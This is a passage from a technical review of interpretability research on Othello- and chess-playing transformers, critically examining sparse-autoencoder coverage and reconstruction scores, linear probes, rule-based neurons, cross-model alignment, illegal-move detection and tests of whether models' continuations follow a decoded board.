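Karvonen and colleagues conclude from the gap between autoencoders and probes that the autoencoders do not capture all the information in the model's activations. The scoring rule may cause part of this gap. A linear probe can combine evidence for and against a piece, whereas the reconstruction rule predicts a piece as soon as one feature above the precision threshold fires and ignores features just below it, such as those with a precision of 0.94. Karvonen and colleagues caution that other ways of recovering the board could give qualitatively different results. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's features, or on the activations it rebuilds, would show how much information is missing.

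A high reconstruction score therefore shows that a simple rule can recover the board from the active features, which is close to an ordinary claim of decodability. The features come from unlabelled data, but researchers need labelled boards to choose the features for each property. They would need a high coverage score to support the claim that any one of these features means "knight on f3".

### Properties that are nearly always true

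A serious weakness of the loose test is that uninformative features can pass it when a property is common. For example, if a property holds in 97% of positions, a feature that is always active has a precision of 0.97 and passes the 0.95 rule.

A feature that fires at random often passes too. If it fires in 40 positions, it can be wrong in two of them and still reach a precision of 0.95. When the property holds in 97% of positions, about 88% of such features pass. When it holds in 90%, about 22% of such features still pass, so an autoencoder with thousands of features could easily contain hundreds that pass by chance.

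The strict test has the same problem, because the always-active feature also scores well on F1. Comparing its AUROC with those of the knight detectors does show that it is a poor detector.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One knight feature | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Ten knight features combined | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.98 |
| Always active, property true in 97% of positions | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

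Both knight detectors score higher than the useless one only on AUROC, and even there the lone knight feature scores barely above guessing. The lone knight feature and the always-active feature have nearly the same precision, but the lone knight feature reduces the error rate from 60% to 2.5%, while the always-active feature's error rate stays at 3%. Researchers could fix the loose rule by requiring a feature to remove most of the error left by simply assuming that the property holds.

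This problem is unavoidable in chess because many pieces stay on their starting squares, and a token's place in the game notation shows roughly how many moves the players have made. A feature that responds to the start of a game is therefore a good detector for most of the starting position. Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect with an autoencoder on activations from after the first layer, where linear probes find very little of the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.52 with pieces on their starting squares included and 0.01 without them, so they exclude those pieces from their main chess scores. The linear probe's score drops only from 0.99 to 0.98 when they exclude both starting squares and empty squares.

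They also scored properties that matter for strategy, for which the random network is a useful baseline. White is about to move in every position.

| Property | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White still has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| White may still castle | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| White can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
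| There is a pin on the board | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| White is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Given the random network's score, the high score of 0.97 for the queen is almost no evidence of what the chess model has learned. Players usually keep their queens for a good part of the game, and Karvonen and colleagues note that scores on a random network can be high when a property correlates with the move number or with patterns in the notation.

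For "White can give check", the baseline shows a problem with the coverage score instead. An always-active feature would score 0.52 if White could give check in about 35% of positions, so the trained network's 0.54 may reflect hardly any real detection. The trained network and the baseline still differ in reconstruction score (0.27 and 0.03), because a base rate of 35% is far too low for an always-active feature to satisfy the 0.95 rule. A moderately common property can therefore inflate the coverage score, but only a very common one inflates the reconstruction score as well.

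A random network is not a sufficient control for every property. The autoencoders' greatest apparent success is "White is in check", with perfect scores on the trained network and near-zero scores on the random one. Chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+", so a feature that detects a plus sign after Black's last move would score 1.00 without any knowledge of the board. The trained network has learned to carry this symbol forward while the random one has not, which would be enough to explain the difference in scores. An autoencoder on the first layer, or a simple classifier on the text itself, would be a better baseline here.

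### Later uses of the two scores

Karvonen and colleagues designed the scores to compare methods for training autoencoders. The usual quality measures, such as the number of active features and how well the model predicts moves from the rebuilt activations, did not distinguish autoencoders with 4,096 features from those with 8,192. The coverage and reconstruction scores were higher for the larger ones. Part of the gain in coverage may be an artefact of the score, since the best of 8,192 candidates will tend to beat the best of 4,096 even if neither set is better on average.

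They also introduced a training method called p-annealing, which replaces the penalty $\sum_i f_i$ with $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. Coverage was higher with p-annealing than with the ordinary penalty, although the argument about combinations implies that it should be lower. With $p = 0.2$, the penalty for two separate features with strengths of 1 is still $2\lambda$, but the penalty for a combined feature with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ is only about $1.07\lambda$. Something besides a preference for combinations must therefore affect how many single-piece detectors an autoencoder learns.

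Bussmann and colleagues obtained another result that doesn't fit the simple argument. Their Matryoshka autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activation several times, from small initial groups of its features as well as from all of them. General features must therefore be useful without the narrow ones, which reduces absorption and composition in language models. On the chess model, this autoencoder performed about as well as other designs when up to roughly 150 features were active at once, and somewhat worse above that. It should have raised coverage if absorption and composition were keeping coverage low. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that 150 active features may be too many for a model with only 512 dimensions, and they base their main conclusions on a larger language model.

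*From States to Dynamics* changes the scores and uses them for a different purpose. Cao and colleagues add "empty" to the list, which gives 192 Othello properties, and use a single threshold for all of them when computing coverage. The shared threshold makes coverage slightly stricter, but including empty squares makes it more lenient, because emptiness is the easiest label to detect and is common. With all three labels, an always-active feature could score up to 0.5, so coverage figures from the two versions are not comparable.

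Cao and colleagues used coverage, reconstruction and two measures of how faithfully the autoencoder rebuilds activations to choose a good setting for each of eight types of autoencoder. They then brought all eight to a similar sparsity, with 184 to 260 features active on average, but reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Bussmann and colleagues instead found similar peak scores across designs. The results may differ because a peak score is measured at each design's best sparsity, and because Cao and colleagues included some newer designs and studied Othello rather than chess. A low reconstruction score for one autoencoder is weak evidence about the model, since another autoencoder on the same activations may recover nearly the whole board.

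Neither score requires an autoencoder. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) applied both to the MLP neurons of newly trained chess models. The paper's own design, MoE-X, divides each MLP into eight smaller ones, called experts. For each token, it uses only the two experts that it predicts will have the fewest active neurons.

| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
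|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary transformer, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from the ordinary transformer's weights | 0.428 | 0.840 |

These scores are for the model's own components, not for a separate network trained to describe it. Researchers can reconstruct much of the board from an ordinary transformer's neurons, even though its training doesn't reward neurons for being sparse or easy to interpret.

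The comparison between the designs is less clear. MoE-X has 16,384 neurons in the layer that Yang and colleagues scored, against 4,096 for the ordinary transformer, so coverage is again computed over more candidates. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, its reconstruction score was slightly below that of the ordinary model with extra training. They argue that this comparison is unfair to MoE-X because each expert processes only a quarter of the tokens. In a separate experiment with ordinary transformers, widening the MLPs to 8,192 neurons raised coverage to 0.53, above the 0.45 of an autoencoder with 4,096 features on a narrower model.

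Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about features on a scale from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. They place successful probes near the bottom and require an intervention for claims near the top. Coverage and reconstruction also belong near the bottom, because both only compare activations with labels. When Davis and colleagues edited combinations of autoencoder features in chess, the predicted moves hardly changed, so a feature that detects a piece does not necessarily control how the model uses it.

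Shi and colleagues also discuss a control that could be applied to the board scores. In language models, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Karvonen and colleagues' baseline randomises the game model and trains the autoencoder normally. The control would instead keep the trained game model and hold the autoencoder's directions near their random starting values. If reconstruction stayed close to 0.95, the score would mostly reflect how easy the board is to read from the model's activations, rather than the features the autoencoder learned.

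## Tests that start from when units are active

Coverage starts with a list of board properties and looks for the best feature for each one. Another family of tests reverses the search. Researchers take a unit of the network, such as a neuron or an autoencoder feature, record when it is active, and then look for a description that fits. If $\phi_i$ is 1 when unit $i$ is active and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of candidate rules about the game, the unit's score is

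$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} F_1(\phi_i; r).$$

The usual result is the share of units that have a good description, which doesn't determine how much of the board those units describe. A network with 100 copies of a perfect detector for a disc on A1 would have 100 well-described units that cover only one of the 64 squares. A network could also represent the complete board across thousands of units, none of which fits a simple rule. Other tests in this family start from the activity of a whole layer and either compare it between models or measure how much it changes from one turn to the next.

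### Neurons that match local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* builds on work by Lin and colleagues (2024), who looked for MLP neurons that respond to the patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is a line made up of an empty square, then one or more opposing discs, then one of the player's own discs. For each neuron, Lin and colleagues looked for a set of patterns, all allowing the same move, such that the neuron is active exactly when at least one of them is on the board. They found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. Those in layers 4 to 6 (of eight, numbered from 0) accounted for 75.2% of all patterns.

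Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns, but 76 of these belong to the four centre squares, where nobody can play. If the 75.2% is a share of all 1,036, it amounts to about 81% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

They considered only patterns for a single move because some neurons are active at every move and would match the set of all patterns perfectly. A similar problem remains even for a single move. G1 is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is on the board, so a neuron that is active whenever G1 is legal matches the full set of G1 patterns. Sixty such neurons, one per square, would account for every pattern, however the network worked out which moves are legal. To show that the network checks patterns separately, researchers need neurons that respond to some of a move's patterns but not others.

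Neurons that are active on the same boards can also push the prediction in opposite directions. When Lin and colleagues silenced pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the matching move fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. Silencing those in layer 7 raised it by 15 points. Lin and colleagues suspect that the last layer evens out the probabilities, because training on random games rewards the model for giving all legal moves equal probability. *I trained OthelloGPT-small, a 600k param model that predicts legal next moves* describes a similar case in 6×6 Othello, in which one feature is active on almost all boards where A1 is legal but lowers A1's score.

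Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a neuron's activation from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is D5 yours?", where each answer determines the next question. In their trees, each prediction uses at most four questions. The questions can be about the owner of any square, the latest move and the discs it flipped, but not earlier moves. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

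Four questions are too few to capture some patterns. A line with three flanked discs involves five squares, so even a neuron that followed such a rule exactly could score badly. A neuron can also score well without following a rule about the board. Lin and colleagues found "clock neurons", whose activity depends mainly on the move number. A tree could predict one of these fairly well by testing whether certain corner and edge squares are still empty, and the neuron would then appear to follow a rule about those squares.

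For this reason, the interventions are better evidence than the fit. Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in several layers at once with the outputs of their trees, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy, so the trees captured most of what later layers need from these neurons.

A finer test checks whether the neurons respond to particular directions. For each of the 60 squares, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They used the trees to find the neurons for one pattern, the target, and silenced them. They then compared positions where only the target pattern was present with positions where only the other was. They also repeated the analysis without the 12 squares next to the centre, where the results were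 weaker.

| Effect on the move's probability | Target pattern, 60 squares | Other pattern, 60 squares | Target pattern, 48 squares | Other pattern, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

This largely answers the worry about neurons that only detect legality, since silencing such neurons should have done equal damage in both sets of positions. But the size of the contrast depends heavily on the measure. The average fall is only about twice as large for the target pattern, and the tenfold difference that Singh and colleagues emphasise appears only in the last row for the 48 outer squares. In 71% of the target cases over all 60 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and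 colleagues conclude that the model must have other ways of predicting these moves.

### How partial rules can add up to a readable board

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves with many independent rules of thumb, although they can't rule out that it has also learned a single short algorithm. This is compatible with linear probes reading the board almost perfectly, because the probes show what information the activations contain, not how the model computed it.

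One example from Lin and colleagues is a layer 1 neuron that pushes the encoded contents of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when the opponent has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is correct if the move flipped the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. If the move flanked nothing in that column, B4 may still hold one of the player's own discs, in which case the neuron pushes the wrong way. They found that the model still settled on the right contents in such cases, but took more layers to do so.

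The residual stream is a sum, so the contributions of different rules add up. Let $w_s$ be the direction that separates "yours" from "mine" on square $s$, $a_i(x)$ the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ the vector that this neuron writes. The neurons' total contribution to the probe's reading is

$$\sum_i a_i(x)\,(w_s \cdot v_i).$$

A linear probe reads only the sum of the rules' contributions, which can be right even when many of them are wrong. If 25 rules each predict a disc's state correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Real rules make correlated errors, which makes the vote less accurate, but later layers can also correct errors from earlier ones. High probe accuracy therefore does not show whether the model used a few exact rules or many rough ones.

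The distinction between rules of thumb and an algorithm is also not sharp here. All 960 legality patterns are instances of one rule, repeated for different squares, directions and distances. An ordinary program would check them in a loop, but a network with eight layers has to check many at the same time. Using separate neurons for separate lines is a natural way to do this, so finding such neurons doesn't show that the model lacks the general rule. The A4 neuron is different because its rule is wrong on some legal boards.

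Maar (2025) offers evidence against a purely rule-based account. He proposed that attention heads copy each disc's owner from earlier positions in the game, giving most weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism agreed with the probe's reading of the real attention output on 81.8% of filled squares. If this is roughly right, much of the board comes from one copying process that applies to every square, and the neurons only update it. Singh and colleagues list Maar's findings among the mechanisms that their trees would miss.

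Maar then tested whether simple rules account for the updates. Each rule specified the direction and length of a line of discs to flip, and the disc at its far end. He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was clearly higher when the rule applied. At each move, he left the neurons for the applicable rules unchanged and set all the others to their average values. If the rules were enough, the probe should have found the same flips as in an ordinary run. The results were no better than when he set every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where he had assigned many neurons to some rule.

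Maar calls this mild evidence against the account of Lin and colleagues. He tested only one family of rules and says his code may contain a bug. His test is also much more demanding than Singh and colleagues' replacement test, which left all the poorly described neurons intact. Both results are consistent with a model in which rule-like neurons matter but are not sufficient on their own. The two studies also examined different tasks. Singh and colleagues found most of their well-described neurons in layers 5 and 6, where the model computes legal moves, while Maar studied how it updates the board.

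### Rules for sparse features

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which would make it hard to describe even if the model followed clear rules. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore fitted decision trees to sparse features. He trained a six-layer model on 6×6 Othello, then trained a transcoder for each layer and ordinary autoencoders on the residual stream. A transcoder is a wide network that stands in for an MLP but has only a few of its features active at a time. Zhang's transcoders had 8,192 features each. The trees could apply up to ten tests to some 700 properties, including the last six moves. The table gives the share of features that a tree matched with an F1 above 0.99.

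| Layer | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features | Accuracy of a linear probe for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.1% | 35.8% | 79.0% |
| Fifth | 4.1% | 10.2% | 98.0% |
| Sixth | 1.8% | 6.8% | 96.8% |

The share of well-described features falls steeply over the same layers in which the board becomes readable. Zhang's examples help explain this. One first-layer feature is active as long as nobody has played on either of two particular squares, and another is active as long as nobody has played on a single square. These rules are equivalent to "empty" labels, which don't require working out any flips. The fifth layer has a feature that detects an opponent's disc on one square, with an F1 of 0.959, but Zhang describes such simple features as rare there.

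Singh and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the most rule-like neurons in late layers. The two studies used different models and scores, but the properties given to the trees may matter as much. Zhang's trees could use recent moves, which early features tend to track, while Singh and colleagues' trees could use little besides the board. A low share may mean only that the researchers didn't include the right properties. Zhang estimates that this is true of 13% to 20% of the features.

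The 58.1% is 150 of the 258 features that Zhang analysed. He left out the rest of the 543 first-layer features in use because they had too few examples, and the 150 are only 28% of all 543. Zhang also balanced the data so that each feature was active in half of the examples, which inflates the scores of rules for rare features, as it does for chess probes. The average first-layer feature is active in about 2.5% of positions. At that rate, a rule with an F1 of 0.99 on balanced data could have an F1 of only 0.83.

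Zhang also edited individual features and checked that the predicted moves changed accordingly, but all six experiments used the same 32-move game. The thesis gives good evidence that many early features have short, nearly exact descriptions, but much weaker evidence about how the model represents the board in the layers where probes can read it.

### Whether autoencoder features beat probes

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, claim that autoencoders give more robust and better separated descriptions of Othello-GPT than linear probes do. They base this mainly on two sets of board maps. For the autoencoder maps, they took up to 50 of the best features from each of ten training runs, keeping only those with an AUROC above 0.7 for the contents of some square, and counted how often each square came up. For the probe maps, they counted, for each square, the MLP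 neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction for that square.

The autoencoder maps have clear structure, with strong corners and edges in the first layer and more activity in the centre in later layers, while the probe maps look more scattered. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that autoencoders capture the model's features better, but the two kinds of map measure different things. The autoencoder maps show which squares have a fairly good single feature, while the probe maps show how many neurons line up with a direction that already reads its square well. We would expect an even probe map if the model represents every square. The strong corners in the autoencoder maps may only reflect that corner discs never flip and are therefore easy to detect.

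An AUROC of 0.7 is also a low threshold. A feature that is active in 60% of positions with a property and 20% of positions without it reaches 0.7. If the property holds in 27% of positions, as it does for a typical disc of a given owner, it holds in only 53% of the positions where the feature is active. Huben and colleagues scored both methods by the same measure, and the probes did far better.

Du and colleagues also report features for stability, meaning that no later move can flip a disc. They chose these features by their AUROC against labels from a program, with a cutoff of 0.8. Move number alone could pass this test, because a disc that becomes stable stays stable. Suppose a square becomes stable at a time that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the game. With time $t$ running from 0 to 1, positions where the square is stable have density $2t$ and the others $2(1-t)$. A feature whose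 strength simply grows with the move number then has an AUROC of

$$\int_0^1 2t \left( \int_0^t 2(1-s)\,ds \right) dt = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

One of their most prominent stability features scores between about 0.80 and 0.85 on many squares along all four edges, which is what a clock would produce. Another scores 0.95 for one corner and then 0.91, 0.89 and 0.88 for the next squares along an edge. That looks like a detector for an occupied corner, since an edge disc in their scheme becomes stable only once it touches another stable disc. (As described, the scheme also ignores colour. A white disc next to a black corner counts as stable, although Black may still be able to flip it.)

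Du and colleagues acknowledge that their "stability" features may instead detect corners or edges, and that the results vary between training runs. They correctly note that a probe can find only what researchers have labelled, but they also used labels to pick out the stability features. A linear probe trained on the same labels would have provided a direct comparison. Their results support the modest claim that some autoencoder features are correlated with the contents or stability of certain squares.

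### Agreement between models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* argues that probes may pick up spurious correlations, don't show how a model arranges its information as a whole, and miss properties such as the spatial relations between squares. Yuan and Søgaard therefore looked for structure that different models share, without using board labels.

They took pairs of models, such as GPT-2 and Mistral, and trained versions without any language pretraining on Othello games. Let the matrices $F_1$ and $F_2$ hold the two models' last-layer activations for the same partial games. Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that turns one into the other:

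$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W} \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

Yuan and Søgaard then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's own. In an unsupervised version, which doesn't use information about which activations belong to the same game, a separate network learns to distinguish mapped activations from real ones while $W$ learns to make them harder to distinguish. The similarity scores ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%, and Yuan and Søgaard consider them stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

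Yuan and Søgaard trained the aligned versions of these models on only 20,000 games. The models' top choices were illegal 15% to 18% of the time on championship games and 27% to 38% of the time on random ones. The versions trained on all the random games had error rates below 0.1%, but the comparison did not include them. The highest similarity, 97.2%, was between two models trained on random games, Bart and Mistral, which chose illegal moves 31.7% and 34.4% of the time. Models that choose illegal moves this often might still share a rough representation of the board, but they can hardly share an accurate one that they use well.

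The models' activations could also be similar for other reasons. Both models receive the same moves, so the move number and latest move are the same for both. Their last-layer activations are used to score the same next moves, so models that make similar predictions should have similar activations there, however they arrived at those predictions. Cosine similarity can also be high when nothing relevant matches. For example, if every activation contained the same constant vector, perpendicular to the part that varies and twice as long, two activations with unrelated varying parts would have a similarity of 0.8. A score for mismatched games or untrained models would show how much of the similarity comes from such effects, but the results table has no such baseline.

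The unsupervised scores are higher than the supervised ones in 5 of 14 comparisons, and for Bart and Mistral on random games the gap is 18 points (97.2% against 79.1%). Knowing the correct pairs should make matching easier, so a high score may not mean that the method has paired the right positions.

The objection about spurious correlations also applies to alignment, because two models can learn the same spurious correlation as easily as the same board representation. Yuan and Søgaard address spatial relations separately. In the examples they show, the token whose vector is closest to that of the model's top move belongs to a neighbouring square. This suggests some knowledge of the layout, but neighbouring squares also tend to become playable at similar times, which could produce the same result.

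None of the alignments involves a board. To test whether the models share a board representation, researchers could train a linear probe on one model, map the other model's activations into the first model's space, and check whether the probe still correctly predicts who owns each square in unseen games. If it did, the models would share a linearly readable board. Without such a test, the scores support only the claim that models trained on the same games have partly similar last layers.

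### How activations change after an illegal move

The rules of Othello describe how the board changes from one state to another. Cao and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT's activations reflect a violation of those rules. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and read the residual stream at that move after layer 5 (again counting from 0).

The first tests used supervised linear probes. One probe classified moves as legal or illegal with 89.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Another classified moves as legal or as one of three types of violation (occupied square, no flanked discs or wrong turn). Its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four classes.

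Moves to occupied squares were the hardest class, with an F1 of 0.64, although occupancy is the easiest part of the board to compute. This may be because the square is full after the move in any case, so a probe can't identify the mistake from the resulting board and has to find a trace of what was there before.

Accurate legality probes are consistent with a model that tracks the board, since legality depends on the board. But the model was trained only on legal games, so some of the difference between the two classes may reflect unfamiliar input rather than a representation of legality. Cao and colleagues also report that the directions for the three types of violation have negative cosine similarities with each other, which they attribute to the types being mutually exclusive. Much of this negative similarity follows from how they compute the directions. They subtract the average of the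 four class vectors from each one, so the four resulting vectors add up to zero. If those vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be $-1/3$, whatever the classes are.

(A separate test connects these changes to the board more directly. Cao and colleagues compared 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with other legal moves from the same positions that leave the disc alone. The board probe's reading of that disc differed by about 14 units of log-odds between the two, a very large gap.)

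Their second method needs no labelled board. If $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$, the length of the step from the previous move is

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2.$$

They compare $d_t$ with its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at the same point in legal games, and reverse the sign so that an unusually short step scores high: $g_t = -(d_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$. The detector then compares the four steps starting at move $t$ with the four before it:

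$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{3} g_{t+i} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_{t-i}\right).$$

A high score means that the steps have become shorter than usual. The AUROC for telling illegal moves from legal ones was 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. When Cao and colleagues measured the steps between the feature strengths of a sparse autoencoder, the best of eight designs reached 0.75 overall. That figure is slightly inflated because they chose the design by its score on the same 500 games.

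At the chosen cutoff, the detector catches 66% of illegal moves but also flags 32% of legal ones. Othello-GPT makes about one illegal move in 500 when it plays out its own games. If the detector had the same rates on those games, only about one in 240 of the moves it flagged would be illegal. The detector also can't score a move until three more have been played.

Cao and colleagues kept the rest of the original game after the replaced move, which complicates the result because some of the later moves may be illegal on the new board. The legal replacements they used for comparison have the same problem, so it can't easily explain the whole difference. But an illegal replacement may disrupt the rest of the game more than a legal one, and the detector could also be responding to those later violations.

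The reason the steps get shorter is also unclear. Shorter steps don't fit the simplest explanation, that step length reflects how many owner labels change. Only flipped discs keep their owner label from one turn to the next, so a move that flips nothing should change more labels than a legal one and produce a longer step, whereas the detector looks for shorter ones. An unfamiliar move may instead make the model's activations less definite overall. Comparing step lengths across legal moves that flip different numbers of discs would help distinguish these explanations. Cao and colleagues claim only a correlation between step length and illegal moves, and the detector does not identify what is on any square.

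## Whether the model's mistakes and continuations follow the decoded board

An edit can show that a model responds to its encoded board. The claim that the model has a world model of the game goes further. It says that past moves affect the predictions only through the board, and that the model applies the rules to that board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes Othello-GPT in roughly this way, as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves, and credits the account to seven earlier studies. If that were the whole procedure, the model would behave as follows:

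- Two move orders that reach the same board would have the same continuations.
- Two different boards would have different continuations somewhere in the rest of the game.
- An illegal prediction would usually be legal on the board that the model had encoded.

A board probe does not test whether the model's mistakes and continuations follow the decoded board. The probe can decode the correct board from activations that also record the order of the moves, and the later layers may use the board or the move order.

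### Two openings that reach the same board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built tests for the two claims about continuations. Suppose one Othello game opens C5, C6, D6 and another D6, C6, C5. In both, the disc on D5 turns black, then white, then black again, and after three moves there are black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4. White has two legal moves, C4 and E6, and every continuation that is legal in one game is legal in the other. A model that tracks only the board should therefore treat the two openings alike, even though their last moves differ.

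Sometimes a test needs more than one move to distinguish two boards. After Black opens with C5 or with D6, White has the same three legal replies (C4, C6 and E6), so a test of the next move can't distinguish the two boards. The two-move continuation C6, C7 can, because after White replies at C6, Black may play C7 if the opening was C5 but not if it was D6.

Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$, which they set at 0.01. After the moves $s$, the accepted continuations are

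$$L_M(s) = \{a_1 \dots a_k : M(a_{j+1} \mid s\,a_1 \dots a_j) > \epsilon \text{ for every } j < k\}.$$

Sequence compression requires $L_M(s_1) = L_M(s_2)$ when $s_1$ and $s_2$ reach the same board. Sequence distinction takes two openings that reach different boards and compares the shortest continuations that separate them under the rules with the shortest that separate them for the model. Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model accepts after one opening and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that also separate the openings under the rules. A model that ignored its input would pass the compression test and fail the distinction test, so a good result requires passing both.

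"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a model which always predicts exactly the legal next moves also has exactly the legal continuations. But a model can come very close on next moves without representing the board at all. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

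### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to Li and colleagues' two models, one trained on random games and the other on championship games.

| Othello model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is very strict. For each pair of openings, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the model, and the pair fails if any move in them falls below the threshold after the other opening. The openings come from boards that at least two of 1,000 random games passed through, so nearly all are early positions with about 50 moves to go. That makes about 1,500 checks per pair. If the checks were independent, a model that failed one check in 500 would pass only about 5% of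 pairs. The random-game model's score of 0.98 is therefore impressive, and the championship model's 0.00 doesn't mean that its predictions after the two openings are unrelated.

The 0.01 threshold also favors the model trained on random games. In those games, every legal move has a true probability well above 0.01, but championship players avoid bad moves, so an accurate model of their play gives many legal moves a probability below 0.01, which lowers its recall. The order of moves can also carry information about who is playing. Someone who reaches a position by an unusual route may be a weaker player, so a perfect predictor of human moves could give different probabilities for the same board and fail the compression test even if it made no mistake about the discs.

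Another test avoids this objection because it checks only whether the model's top choice is legal. Vafa and colleagues had each model play games by choosing its most probable move each turn, but replaced some of these choices with other legal moves. The table gives the percentage of games in which every move was legal.

| Model and replacement | 0% replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
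| Championship, random legal move | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Championship, least likely legal move | 100 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Random games, random legal move | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Random games, least likely legal move | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 |

At a 1% replacement rate, about 55% of 60-move games contain no replacement. If all of those games stayed legal, then only about a quarter of the games with at least one random replacement stayed legal.

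The perfect score without replacements is the surprising figure. The championship model's top choice is illegal in 5.17% of validation positions, and at that rate only about 4% of 60-move games would be entirely legal. Playing its own top choices presumably keeps the model close to games like those in its training data. If every trial began from the starting position, all the games without replacements were also the same game. With 10% of moves replaced at random, the usual error rate would leave about 6% of games legal, close to the measured 5%. With half the moves replaced, it would leave about 20%, because the model chooses fewer moves, but only 1% stayed legal. So the model gets worse on unfamiliar boards, although its usual error rate explains much of the drop.

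Vafa and colleagues write that the two models perform similarly on the earlier tests. This understates the differences Li and colleagues reported. The championship model's top choice was illegal far more often, and its board was much harder to decode. It is therefore not an example of a model that produces incoherent continuations even though its board can be decoded almost perfectly.

The same paper's model of Manhattan taxi routes, trained on random walks through the streets, comes closer to such a case. A linear probe read the current intersection with 99% accuracy, and the distinction scores were 0.99 and 1.00, but compression was only 0.50. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model often accepted a continuation after one and rejected it after the other. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced this failure, raising compression to about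 0.8, and left the distinction scores almost unchanged.

### What a model learns from a new task

A model that has organised its knowledge around the board might also use the board when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by fine-tuning sequence models, or training them further on a small new dataset. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other move lists. They repeated this with 100 datasets. If the model generalises by board, its predictions for two move lists that reach the same board should match in every repetition, while its predictions for different boards should sometimes differ.

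They score each tendency from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect) and compare the scores with those of networks trained on the same small tasks from random weights.

| Network | Same board, same answer: random start | After Othello training | Different boards, different answers: random start | After Othello training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
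| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time and carries a running state forward, as does Mamba, a newer design. Training on Othello made both much better at treating the same board alike but somewhat worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer did not improve at the first and got worse at the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

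An advantage of this test is that it gives the same result whether researchers label discs by colour or by owner, because it depends only on whether two boards are the same. The choice of labels greatly affects linear probes.

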